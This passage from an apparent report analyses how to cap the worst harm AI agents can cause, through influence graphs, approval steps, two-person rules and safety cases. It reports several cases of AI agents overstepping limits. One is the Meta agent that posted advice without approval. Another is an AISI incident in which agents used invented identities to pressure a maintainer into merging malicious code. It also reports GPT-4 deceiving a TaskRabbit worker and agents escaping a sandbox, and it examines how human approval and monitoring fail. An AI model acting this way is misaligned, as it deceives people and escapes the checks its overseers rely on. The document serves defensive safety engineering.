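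Each agent in Parisel's model has a list of resources it can read or write. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, such as a shared queue. Two agents that can exchange messages can influence each other, even if the messages are meant to go only one way, because a reply can carry instructions back. An arrow marks each influence large enough to matter. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

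Suppose one agent requests the release of a confidential file and a second agent decides whether to grant the request. A review of the second agent's permissions would rate it as harmless because it cannot read the file, but it controls who can. The requesting agent can influence the approval of its own request if it also writes the evidence that the second agent relies on, even though neither agent has an excessive permission.

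Parisel calls this "decision manipulation" and flags any pair in which an agent can influence the one that approves its access. The model also flags pairs in which the approver can influence the agent, because together they can do what neither could alone. A third test finds connected agents that link parts of a company meant to stay separate, such as production systems and financial controls. The experiment in which favourable assessments raised risky approvals from 15.7% to 34.0% suggests that influence over an approver is a realistic concern.

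A closure can represent the same situation with one rule: the ability to request access to the file and the ability to approve that access together give the ability to read the file. The closure of the two agents' combined capabilities then includes reading the file, though neither agent's own closure does. Someone still has to notice that approval is a capability and write the rule.

### How far apart two resources are

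To decide which influences matter, Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with divisions at the top, then departments, teams and individual files. The distance between two resources depends on the lowest level they share. It is 1/2 if they share only the top of the tree, 1/8 if they share a division, 1/32 if they share a department and 1/128 if they share a team. For sensitive resources, Parisel multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 and 2.

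If one agent can influence another, the model calculates the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. It draws an arrow only if that distance is at least equal to a threshold the company chooses. In Parisel's invented example, the requesting agent can write a report in the finance department, and the approving agent can read a deployment policy in engineering. Both departments belong to the operations division, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. This equals the threshold, so the model draws the arrow and flags the pair.

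A company passes Parisel's test if no agent's effective autonomy covers resources that are too far apart, someone has explicitly permitted every arrow, and no pair of agents is flagged. The test needs little computing power. With 50 agents and 20 actions each, the basic comparison takes fewer than a million steps. Collecting the inputs is much more work, because the company has to describe every resource, approval and boundary correctly and keep the descriptions up to date.

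Parisel has demonstrated the model only on an invented company and leaves measuring how well the thresholds and warnings perform to future work. A warning identifies an arrangement that someone should review. It doesn't show that the agents intend to cooperate, that one can command the other, or that data has ever moved between them. The model also doesn't represent time, so it can't show whether an approval expires before anyone could misuse it.

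The distance is also a poor measure of harm. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource. An agent permitted only to read and delete PocketOS's production database would get the lowest possible score. Parisel acknowledges that the measure ignores how severe an operation is. The measure also leaves out loss of service, financial loss and physical safety.

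The threshold can make the model miss the arrangement it is designed to find. If the requesting and approving agents used only resources within one finance team, the distance between them would be at most 2 × 1/128, or about 0.016. This is far below the example's threshold, so the model would draw no arrow and wouldn't flag the pair, even if the file contained every employee's salary.

An analyst who wants a severity cap could avoid this by setting the threshold to zero. The model would then have an arrow wherever one agent can influence another at all, and the analyst could calculate one closure for each connected group of agents. The result would be larger and contain more false alarms, but it would not depend on where a file sits in the company's structure. If an agent can install skills or start other agents, the owner has to repeat the calculation before each addition or forbid additions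 during the run.

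## People who act for the agent

An employee at Meta asked for technical help on an internal forum, and a software engineer gave the question to an in-house AI agent to analyse. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours Meta engineers could see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to see. The Information first reported the incident in March 2026, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*.

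Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale. It lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, a source said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Meta's internal report pointed to other, unspecified issues, so the bad advice was only one of the causes.

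In NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton says, "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question." Clayton added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

As far as the published accounts show, the agent could read the question and write on the forum, but it could not change who saw Meta's data. The employee was able to change that access and did so. An analyst who looked only at the agent's permissions would have found none that could expose any records.

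The missing approval may not have mattered much. If the agent had asked first, the engineer might well have approved the answer, since it was convincing enough for a colleague to act on. The engineer could also have read the answer privately and pasted it into the forum, with the same result.

### The reach of an agent that only writes

An agent that can only write text still has the authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, to cause whatever its readers will do in response. At Meta, the confused deputy was a person who used their legitimate access on the advice of an agent that had no such access.

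Nobody can predict exactly what readers of the agent's output will do, but an analyst can assume the worst about them, as Miller and Shapiro do about programs. The analyst combines the agent's permissions with those of every reader, then works out everything the combination makes possible. This is the same closure calculation as for add-ons, except that some of the capabilities belong to people.

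The bound can still be useful, because employees have limited permissions of their own. In a hypothetical case, a help agent posts answers on a forum that 300 employees read. Of these, 298 can each expose at most the 500 customer records they manage. The other two are administrators, and either can make the whole database of one million records public.

The administrators therefore determine the cap, which is one million records. If they stop using the forum, the cap falls to 298 × 500, or 149,000 records. If the agent also answers each person privately, one bad answer can expose at most 500 records.

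These lower figures hold only if no reader passes the advice on to an administrator, as a conscientious employee might when they don't have the access to fix a problem themselves. The figures also leave out things an employee can do that the company's access rules don't cover, such as phoning a customer, signing a letter or carrying a disk out of the building.

### Approval given by habit

Many owners rely on a person to approve each risky step an agent takes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

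Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe and deserve approval. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.)

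The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, and people may take more care when they have something to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the commands were obviously dangerous. Anthropic published the figures to support a product change that replaces most approval requests with an automated classifier. Even allowing for all this, the refusal rate would have to be several times higher for approval to be a dependable limit.

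Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability helps to explain the result. They wanted protection that people routinely apply correctly. When an agent sends a long stream of requests and nearly all are harmless, users get used to saying yes, and that habit can lead them to approve a harmful one. Some users give up the protection altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approvals or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approvals.

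An approval step lowers P(F) but leaves C almost unchanged, because the agent can still bring about any action that a tired person might approve.

People seem to be more demanding about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. This is only weak evidence of greater care, because someone may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because it looks dangerous. Still, an owner who wants people to notice danger would probably do better to ask them a few questions about whole tasks than hundreds about single commands.

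### A maintainer who refused

An agent can reach people who don't work for its owner. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

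In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It could propose the change, but only the project's maintainers, the people who look after the code, could approve it. The agent researched the maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to get other people to run malicious code. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code only in a secure, isolated environment.

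Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the behaviour came from persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the intended scope. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the right instructions.

AISI is not certain when, or how far, the agents understood that their actions were real. Its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". Even if the agents believed the targets were fictional, any harm to them would have been real.

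Most of the public evidence is AISI's own account, and AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American. It plans to have METR conduct an independent review. AISI stresses that it observed a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. But the runs show that an agent with internet access may try to recruit strangers.

The refusal is good evidence that people can stop an agent, but it is weaker evidence that they will. AISI writes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. This maintainer was also better prepared than most people, since checking code from strangers is part of a maintainer's work, and a payroll clerk or receptionist gets less practice at checking what strangers send.

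An agent can also ask many people to do something harmful. If one in 1,000 would agree, and each decides independently, an agent that asks 3,000 people has a 95% chance of finding at least one who agrees.

An agent can also harm many more people than it contacts, because one approval can affect people other than the one who gives it. If the maintainer had accepted the code, everyone who installed the next version of the project might have received it.

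### Help that an agent can buy

Money gives people another reason to act for an agent. Claudius, Anthropic's shop agent, could pay for physical help and tried to hire a security officer. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker from TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve one of the visual puzzles that keep bots off websites. It gave the worker a false reason for needing help.

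The evidence is modest because Anthropic and Andon Labs had set up the shop's arrangement in advance, the job offer came to nothing, and researchers assisted GPT-4 during its test. These cases show that a model can ask for paid help and that people will sometimes give it, but not how well an agent would manage a workforce by itself.

A spending limit controls how much help an agent can buy, but not what the people it hires can do. A $500 prepaid card can pay for 20 hours of work at $25 an hour, or for one person to spend five minutes in a sensitive server room. The price of a job is a poor guide to the harm it could cause, which depends on what the hired person can reach.

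The people involved can be honest. One worker might collect a parcel and another deliver it, and neither would have reason to object. This is another case of composition, with people carrying out steps that are harmless on their own.

### Models against debate champions

Persuasion takes an agent almost no effort, and models have become good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AISI, compared models with several groups of people. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a model.

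In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to a model about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The selected laypeople were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

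| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | The models' lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then tried again, after about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the models' effect was still 4.1 points larger.

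The lead disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally, a model sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. A typical conversation with an unrestricted model contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 for a restricted one. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at telling when their partner's claims were inaccurate. This may help explain why a wrong but detailed technical answer can convince an engineer.

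The fourth experiment measured actions rather than opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of the bonus to that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

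### From an opinion to a harmful act

None of this measures whether a model can get someone to do harm. The participants had volunteered for a paid conversation, and they lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. They could donate at most £1, which they had just received, to a cause most people approve of. Someone who exposes a database or opens a locked door risks losing their job and may feel guilty. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may differ when the stakes are higher or among people who would not sign up for such conversations.

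The donation results also suggest that moving people to act is harder than the threefold difference implies. The model raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and the rest of its lead came from larger gifts. For a harmful act, the share of people who do it at all usually matters more than how much each person does, because one person who leaks a password may be enough.

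The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about lasting influence on opinion, but less so about a single harmful act, because an employee who approves a transfer at the end of a 14-minute chat has done the damage before they change their mind.

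Human swindlers talk strangers into harmful acts every day, and these experiments give no reason to think that a capable model would be worse at it in text. An analyst should therefore assume that an agent that can converse freely may be able to talk people into whatever a skilled human persuader could. Many models will refuse to try, and many people will refuse to comply, but an analyst setting a severity cap can't rely on either.

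Ordinary software could enforce the researchers' restriction on length and speed from outside the model. The restriction would make an agent less persuasive, but also somewhat less useful. The restricted models still matched the coached debaters, so harmful persuasion would be less likely but still possible.

### Two keys

Under a two-person rule, the system carries out a dangerous action only after two people have approved it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege to people. At Meta, such a rule might have given a second engineer the chance to question the change before any data became visible.

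The rule fully restores the cap if the agent can influence only one of the two people. In the invented company, suppose that opening the database to the public requires both administrators, and only one of them reads the forum. The agent and its readers can then no longer open the database with their combined permissions, so the cap falls from one million records to the 149,000 that the other readers manage. This holds only if the second administrator checks the change against the systems themselves, because the agent could influence both administrators if the first just forwarded its explanation.

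When an agent can reach both people, the worst case stays the same and only its probability falls, though it may not fall much. If two people like Anthropic's testers each had an independent 13.6% chance of refusing a dangerous command, at least one would refuse it about 25% of the time.

Two reviewers may also miss the same things. Anthropic gave its classifier the same 1,053 commands as the testers, and its totals imply this breakdown:

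| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier had allowed, about 5%, compared with 13.6% of commands overall. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The judgments of two people who work in the same team, read the same explanation and trust each other may well overlap even more. The second may also approve because they see that the first has.

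An agent can defeat the two-person rule if the system counts accounts instead of people. AISI's agent invented several identities to support its own proposal. Each key therefore has to belong to someone whose identity the owner has checked, and the agent must not have access to either person's login.

The rule also takes up a second person's time and delays urgent work, so it makes sense to reserve it for the few actions that could do great and permanent harm, such as deleting the last backup or publishing customer data. People should also read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them, although the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The person approving an action should see a description of its exact effect, written by ordinary software and not by the agent. AP2 requires this for purchases when the buyer is present.

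### When the agent can write to strangers

Inside a company, an analyst can usually still estimate the cap on harm. The cap may be very high, but the agent's owner can list the people who read the agent's output, look up their permissions and require two people for the worst actions. When the readers are strangers, the owner doesn't know what they can reach, can't reduce their permissions and can't impose a two-person rule on their companies.

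Multiplying the number of contacts by an estimated harm per person doesn't give an upper limit on the harm, just as it didn't for the hypothetical support agent's 2,000 customers. The estimate is even less reliable for strangers, because one recipient might ignore the message and another might maintain software that millions of people use.

When people act for the agent, the prepaid balance still limits what the agent can spend, and a flow rule still limits which records it can disclose itself. An owner can report the figures for these partial limits separately and state that there is no figure for harm done through outsiders.

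Fixed templates, one of the remedies for the support agent, can also restore a useful limit. If the agent can only choose among 20 replies, with no blanks to fill in, someone can read all 20 and consider the worst that each could lead a customer to do. The agent may send the wrong reply, but it can't invent an excuse, a payment account or technical advice. This suits routine questions about deliveries and opening hours but is useless for negotiation.

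For an agent that must talk freely with the public, C has no reliable value, so the inequality E[H] ≤ P(F) × C gives no useful bound. The owner has to rely instead on evidence about the agent's behaviour, such as tests of the model, monitoring of its conversations and reports from the people it talks to.

Companies already accept this risk with human staff. Nobody calculates a severity cap for a salesperson with a telephone, which is a fair reason not to demand a number for every agent. But an agent can talk to thousands of people at once, while a salesperson can hold only so many conversations in a day. A fault in the model may also appear in every conversation, whereas human colleagues don't all make the same mistake at the same moment. The owner could limit the agent to 40 conversations a day, which would bring its reach closer to one employee's but remove much of the reason for using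 an agent.

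## Writing a severity cap into a safety case

An agent that talks freely with strangers has no reliable severity cap, but someone can count what other agents are able to affect. The owner of such an agent may have to convince a manager, an insurer or a regulator that its cap is real. Dangerous industries present such arguments, with the evidence for them, in a safety case.

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set the goals, and the operators, who knew their plants best, had to show how they met them. Offshore oil and the railways adopted the method after disasters of their own. But after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in 2006, a review drew attention to safety cases that had become paperwork and did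 little for safety. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted the method because it seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch for a general-purpose model, the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million a year.
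- The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it.
- The evidence supports the smallest claims. It may consist of test results, proofs, expert judgments or records of how staff work.
- The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and which changes require a new case.

The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The objective must also be a claim about an outcome. "The agent has only the permissions it needs" describes the system's design, so it can be a step in the argument but not its conclusion. A severity cap, such as "No single run can cause more than $10,000 of harm," is a claim about an outcome.

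*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also lists "defeaters", or reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. A developer who states them in advance shows the reviewer where to look for weaknesses.

### Limited ability and limited reach

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for an inability argument, which claims that a model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. Their subject is hacking. The argument starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down in three steps:

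1. The developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a "technical non-expert", someone with technical skills but no expertise in cybersecurity, find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. The developer picks test tasks that stand in for each risk model, such as capture-the-flag exercises.
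3. The developer runs the tests and shows that the model scores below a set threshold.

Each step depends on an assumption. The list of risk models has to be complete, the tasks have to resemble real attacks, and the testers have to draw out everything the model can do. The last assumption fails if the testers don't try hard enough or if the model deliberately does badly.

The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. This makes the list logically complete, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row did, but no one can test a model on attacks that are still unknown. For novel attacks, the template therefore relies on monitoring after release and a plan for responding quickly. Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm could come faster than the response. They call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind.

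An argument from limited reach relies on what the model can access, whatever its capabilities. It can hold even for an excellent hacker if the machine the model runs on has no route to anything worth hacking. Buhl and colleagues would class this as a control argument, in which safeguards prevent the harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also separates claims about constraints from claims about capabilities, though it expects real cases to mix them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reason for preferring constraints that applies whatever the hazard, which is that restricting what a system can post online or edit on a computer can prevent "unexpected harms from unexpected actions".

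Changing the model affects an inability argument more than an argument based on a severity cap. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's test results approach the threshold. Models have since broken into several real companies during hacking exercises, so their developers can hardly use this argument for cyber risk any more. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that suppliers may also update a model without asking the company that uses it. An inability argument then needs new tests, but the new model starts with the same reach as the old one if the machine, keys and network stay the same.

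But an argument from reach usually relies on a smaller argument about inability, because a software barrier holds only if the agent cannot break it. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026. The AI Security Institute expects arguments about safeguards to keep relying on some claims about inability. The owner of a capped agent therefore has to test the barrier again whenever the model becomes more capable. That is still less work than testing for every harmful ability, because the testers have one barrier to attack and can tell whether they got through. There is even less to test if the owner removes a connection instead of guarding it with software.

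### Hazards and context

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares safety cases for advanced AI with those in older industries and finds that the AI cases depend too much on tests run just before release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. The paper also criticises the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

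A severity cap answers the complaint about late testing fairly well, because leaving out a network connection is a design decision, not a test score. The paper also recommends that developers identify hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the others, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk. An owner with a cap still needs most of this. The cap limits the worst loss, but the owner also needs a list of likely failures to see which ones will cost money every week and are worth fixing.

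However, the paper's examples of reducing severity include guardrails that make a model less likely to behave harmfully. These lower the probability of failure, not the cap on severity.

Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case should cover the whole system, including the ordinary software, hardware and people around the model. They make separate arguments for the model, the system that contains it, and the ethical trade-offs, so that making the system safer doesn't unjustifiably reduce privacy, fairness or people's autonomy. A severity cap belongs in the argument about the system, because it depends on what the model connects to.

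The worst harm an agent can do also depends on where it is used. One example is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. A single wrong recommendation, such as a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high, could do serious harm. In another setting, a program that outputs only a number may be able to do nothing worse than waste money.

### An invented coding agent

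This example and its figures are invented. A parcel company has a program that forecasts how many vans one depot should hire for the next day. A coding agent tries to improve the program. The agent works on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that the company deletes afterwards. The machine holds a copy of the program and five years of daily parcel counts, without names or addresses. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and each run has a prepaid computing budget of $100.

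When the agent finishes, ordinary software tests the new version and installs it on a sealed server. The server outputs only the number of vans to hire, a whole number from 0 to 40. Nobody reads the agent's code or its notes.

That last feature is unusual. In a similar example, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a coding agent that can propose a bug fix but cannot merge it into the main program. OpenAI says the effect of a harmful proposal is contained before it reaches production. This holds only if whoever approves the change notices the harm, since approved code can do whatever the production program can do. The parcel company instead restricts the environment where the code will run. Its worst case includes a deliberately malicious program, so the cap doesn't depend on anyone spotting one.

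Each van carries 100 parcels and costs $300 a day. Each late parcel costs the company $10. On the worst possible day, the program forecasts no vans when the depot needs 40, so 4,000 parcels are late and the company loses $40,000. If the program forecasts 40 vans when the depot needs none, the idle vans cost $12,000.

A bad forecast could repeat every day, so the company also limits the total loss. Each evening, ordinary software calculates the cost of the day's forecast error and adds it to a running total. When the total reaches $20,000, the software permanently restores the old program. At the start of the final day, the total is still below $20,000, and that day can add at most $40,000. The total cost of one version's forecasts is therefore always less than $60,000, and the total for the whole run, including its computing budget, is less than $60,100.

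This limit is inconvenient for the company. Even a good forecast is rarely exactly right, and ordinary errors of $200 a day would use up the allowance in 100 days. The company would then have to start again with a new version, which would have its own cap.

The objective of the safety case is the claim "no single run can cause more than $60,100 of harm". It covers one run at one depot with this equipment, as long as nobody acts on text the agent has written. The argument has one sub-claim for each of the three conditions for a severity cap.

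| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubts that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement: systems outside the agent hold it to every limit, whatever it does | A connection test before each run; attempts by a strong hacking model to break out; a trial with a program that always forecasts zero vans, to check that the evening software removes it | The agent, or the program it wrote, breaks out; someone changes a setting after the test |
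| Authority: the van number and $100 of computing are the only ways a run can affect anything outside | A list of every connection, key and output, with everything else blocked; a search of the machines by someone who didn't build them | A forgotten key; a log that carries the agent's words to a developer; an extra function in the model's API |
| Value: no forecast can cost more than $40,000 in a day | Van prices, customer contracts, and the depot's records and staff | Some parcels contain medicine; a day of late parcels loses a large customer |

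If all three sub-claims are true, the objective follows by arithmetic. A defeater for any of them is enough to bring it down.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) helps with the doubts about enforcement. It argues that a sandbox works only if it covers every relevant effect, and it names three ways around one: an unrestricted command shell, a helper tool that runs outside the sandbox, and an unfiltered communication channel. The parcel company's test software is such a helper tool, because it runs the agent's code. If it runs that code on a machine that holds the company's other keys, the code could use those keys despite the sealed server.

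The doubt about medicine is different, because no test of the machines could reveal it. Suppose that 30 parcels a day contain prescription drugs. The network is still sealed and the van number is still the only output, but a late parcel could now kill someone, so the $10 price is wrong. The company would have to send those parcels by a service that doesn't use the forecast, or give up the claim.

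The log is harder to deal with. A developer will probably investigate an odd forecast eventually by reading the code, including any comments the agent left in it. The agent's text then reaches someone with a company login. The company can remove all comments automatically and let developers inspect the code only on an isolated machine, but they will still remember what they read. The scope therefore excludes harm that follows from reading the agent's text. A stricter reviewer might reject this exclusion and require the company to count everything those developers can access.

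Buhl and colleagues suggest that an outside party could write an opposing document, or risk case, to counter the developer's wish to believe the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. An opponent still seems useful, at least for a severity cap, because the task is well defined. The opponent has to find one effect that is missing from the list or could do more harm than the list states.

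### From a list of failures to a list of effects

For its argument, the parcel company has to list every effect that a run can have outside its machines and every asset that those effects can damage. It doesn't list the ways the agent might fail, because the same $60,100 cap covers bugs, planted instructions and hidden goals.

Fail-safe defaults reduce the danger of omissions from the list of effects. If the company blocks every connection that is not on the list, leaving something off usually stops the agent from working instead of letting harm through.

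The list of assets has no such protection, since a parcel can contain medicine whether or not anyone wrote it down. But a short list of effects makes the list of assets easier to complete. The company can ask the depot's staff what could happen if the wrong number of vans arrived, which they know from experience, instead of having to work out what a malicious agent might damage in general.

The exchange therefore works best when an agent has few outputs and each can take only a small range of values. It also helps if the possible losses have known prices and the agent cannot create new keys, tools or helpers. A coding agent on an ordinary developer's laptop has none of these advantages. It may have a browser, a mailbox and dozens of saved logins, and people read what it writes. A list of everything it could affect would be about as incomplete as a list of everything that could go wrong with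 it, so its owner would gain little from the exchange.

Even a finished list goes out of date. Buhl and colleagues recommend treating a safety case as a living document and stating which events trigger an update. For a severity cap, many of those events will have nothing to do with AI, such as the company signing a contract with a pharmacy or someone connecting the sealed server to the office printer.

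Permissions also tend to grow. In its security guidance on agents, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading data because that is quick. Later the agent has to fix the problems it finds, so the team grants it more access than it needs without rethinking the role. The original cap no longer holds after the first change, even though each change may look reasonable.

### Fifty depots with the same fault

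Suppose the company has 50 depots and runs one copy of the agent for each. Excluding computing budgets, the limit at each depot is $60,000, so the copies together can lose up to $3 million. A single run still can't cause more than $60,100 of harm, but the $3 million total matters more to the company.

If each run has a 1% chance of producing a version that loses the full $60,000, and the runs fail independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one depot has a bad version. A loss of more than $1 million would take at least 17 bad depots, and the chance of that is far below one in a billion. But all 50 copies use the same model, so they could fail together, for example if the supplier's latest update makes every copy misread public holidays. If they always fail together, there is a 1% chance of losing the whole $3 million. The expected loss is $30,000 in both cases, so a company that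 looked only at the average would not notice the difference.

Goemans and colleagues explicitly make a related assumption in their template, that risks which are acceptable one by one remain acceptable together. They note that a full safety case would have to defend this assumption. A safety case for 50 copies of one model would need to defend it in detail.

A shared budget is the obvious fix, but it works only if its steps happen in the right order. For example, the company could allow losses of $200,000 across all depots and have one central program keep the total.

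| Arrangement | Most that 50 depots can lose |
|---|---|
| A separate limit for each depot | $3,000,000 |
| A shared $200,000, with losses added each evening | Just under $2,200,000 |
| A shared $200,000, with possible losses reserved each morning | $200,000 |

The evening total comes too late, because it could be just below $200,000 when all 50 depots have their worst possible day, and that day would add $2 million before the central program can react.

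In the last arrangement, a depot may use the agent's forecast only after it has reserved the most that the forecast could cost that day. In the evening, the central program keeps what the depot actually lost and releases the rest. At every moment,

losses so far + amounts reserved ≤ $200,000

so the total loss can never exceed the budget, even if every copy fails on the same morning.

This is strict, because at $40,000 per depot only five depots could use the new forecasts at once. The company can let more depots use them by narrowing what each copy may do. If a depot accepts only forecasts within two vans of the old program's, the new version can cause at most 200 more late parcels a day than the old program, at a cost of $2,000. All 50 depots together then reserve $100,000. If every forecast were as bad as possible, the budget would run out after two days and every depot would go back to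 the old program. But the agent can now improve a forecast by at most two vans, which may be too little to justify running it.

The central program is also a new shared part, so one fault in it could remove the limit for all 50 depots at once. It should be very simple, and a depot that gets no answer from it should use the old program. The prices also need to be reviewed, because the harm from 50 simultaneous failures may well be more than 50 times the harm from one. A depot with no vans can perhaps borrow some from a neighbour, but that won't work if all 50 have none, and a national customer might leave.

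### What current guidance asks for

OpenAI's guide for companies, published in August 2026, comes closest to recommending a severity cap. It defines an agent's "effective blast radius" as the harm still possible after security controls, and its "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision. The guide recommends that companies assess each agent's blast radius, note which effects are hard to reverse, and test tools in combination as well as individually, but it doesn't recommend quantifying any of this.

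The guide's definitions are also looser than a cap requires. Elsewhere it describes the blast radius as the "plausible" harm that remains, which leaves out any harm the assessor finds implausible. The maximum completed effect includes only what the agent can do before the next independent decision, but that decision may not stop the agent. People in Anthropic's approval experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The maximum completed effect also covers only a single outcome, so an agent that could make a thousand small payments might score the same as one that could make only one.

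Microsoft's guidance focuses on permissions. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner, roles built around small tasks, an approved list of tools, and extra privileges that expire. It also recommends analysing the permissions of several roles together, because roles that are reasonable individually can together allow a harmful chain of actions. This would help an analyst work out what an agent has authority to do, but the guidance has no step for putting a value on the harm.

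The 2026 Singapore Consensus similarly includes a principle of least privilege, under which an agent has only the permissions it needs for the current task and any increase requires explicit authorization. This narrows permissions during the work as well as at the start, but the principle doesn't include a figure for the worst harm an agent could do.

Government guidance is more cautious about where to use agents. Guidance released by CISA and its partner agencies in May 2026 recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the guidance's advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility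 and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. An organisation needs some idea of the worst outcome to tell whether a task is low-risk, so the recommendation about low-risk tasks depends on a severity estimate, although it doesn't call for a written one.

NIST, the American standards agency, announced plans in August 2025 to adapt its existing federal security controls to AI systems, including agents, as Waters reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). Such controls specify which safeguards an organisation should have, but they don't establish how much harm an agent could still do with them in place.

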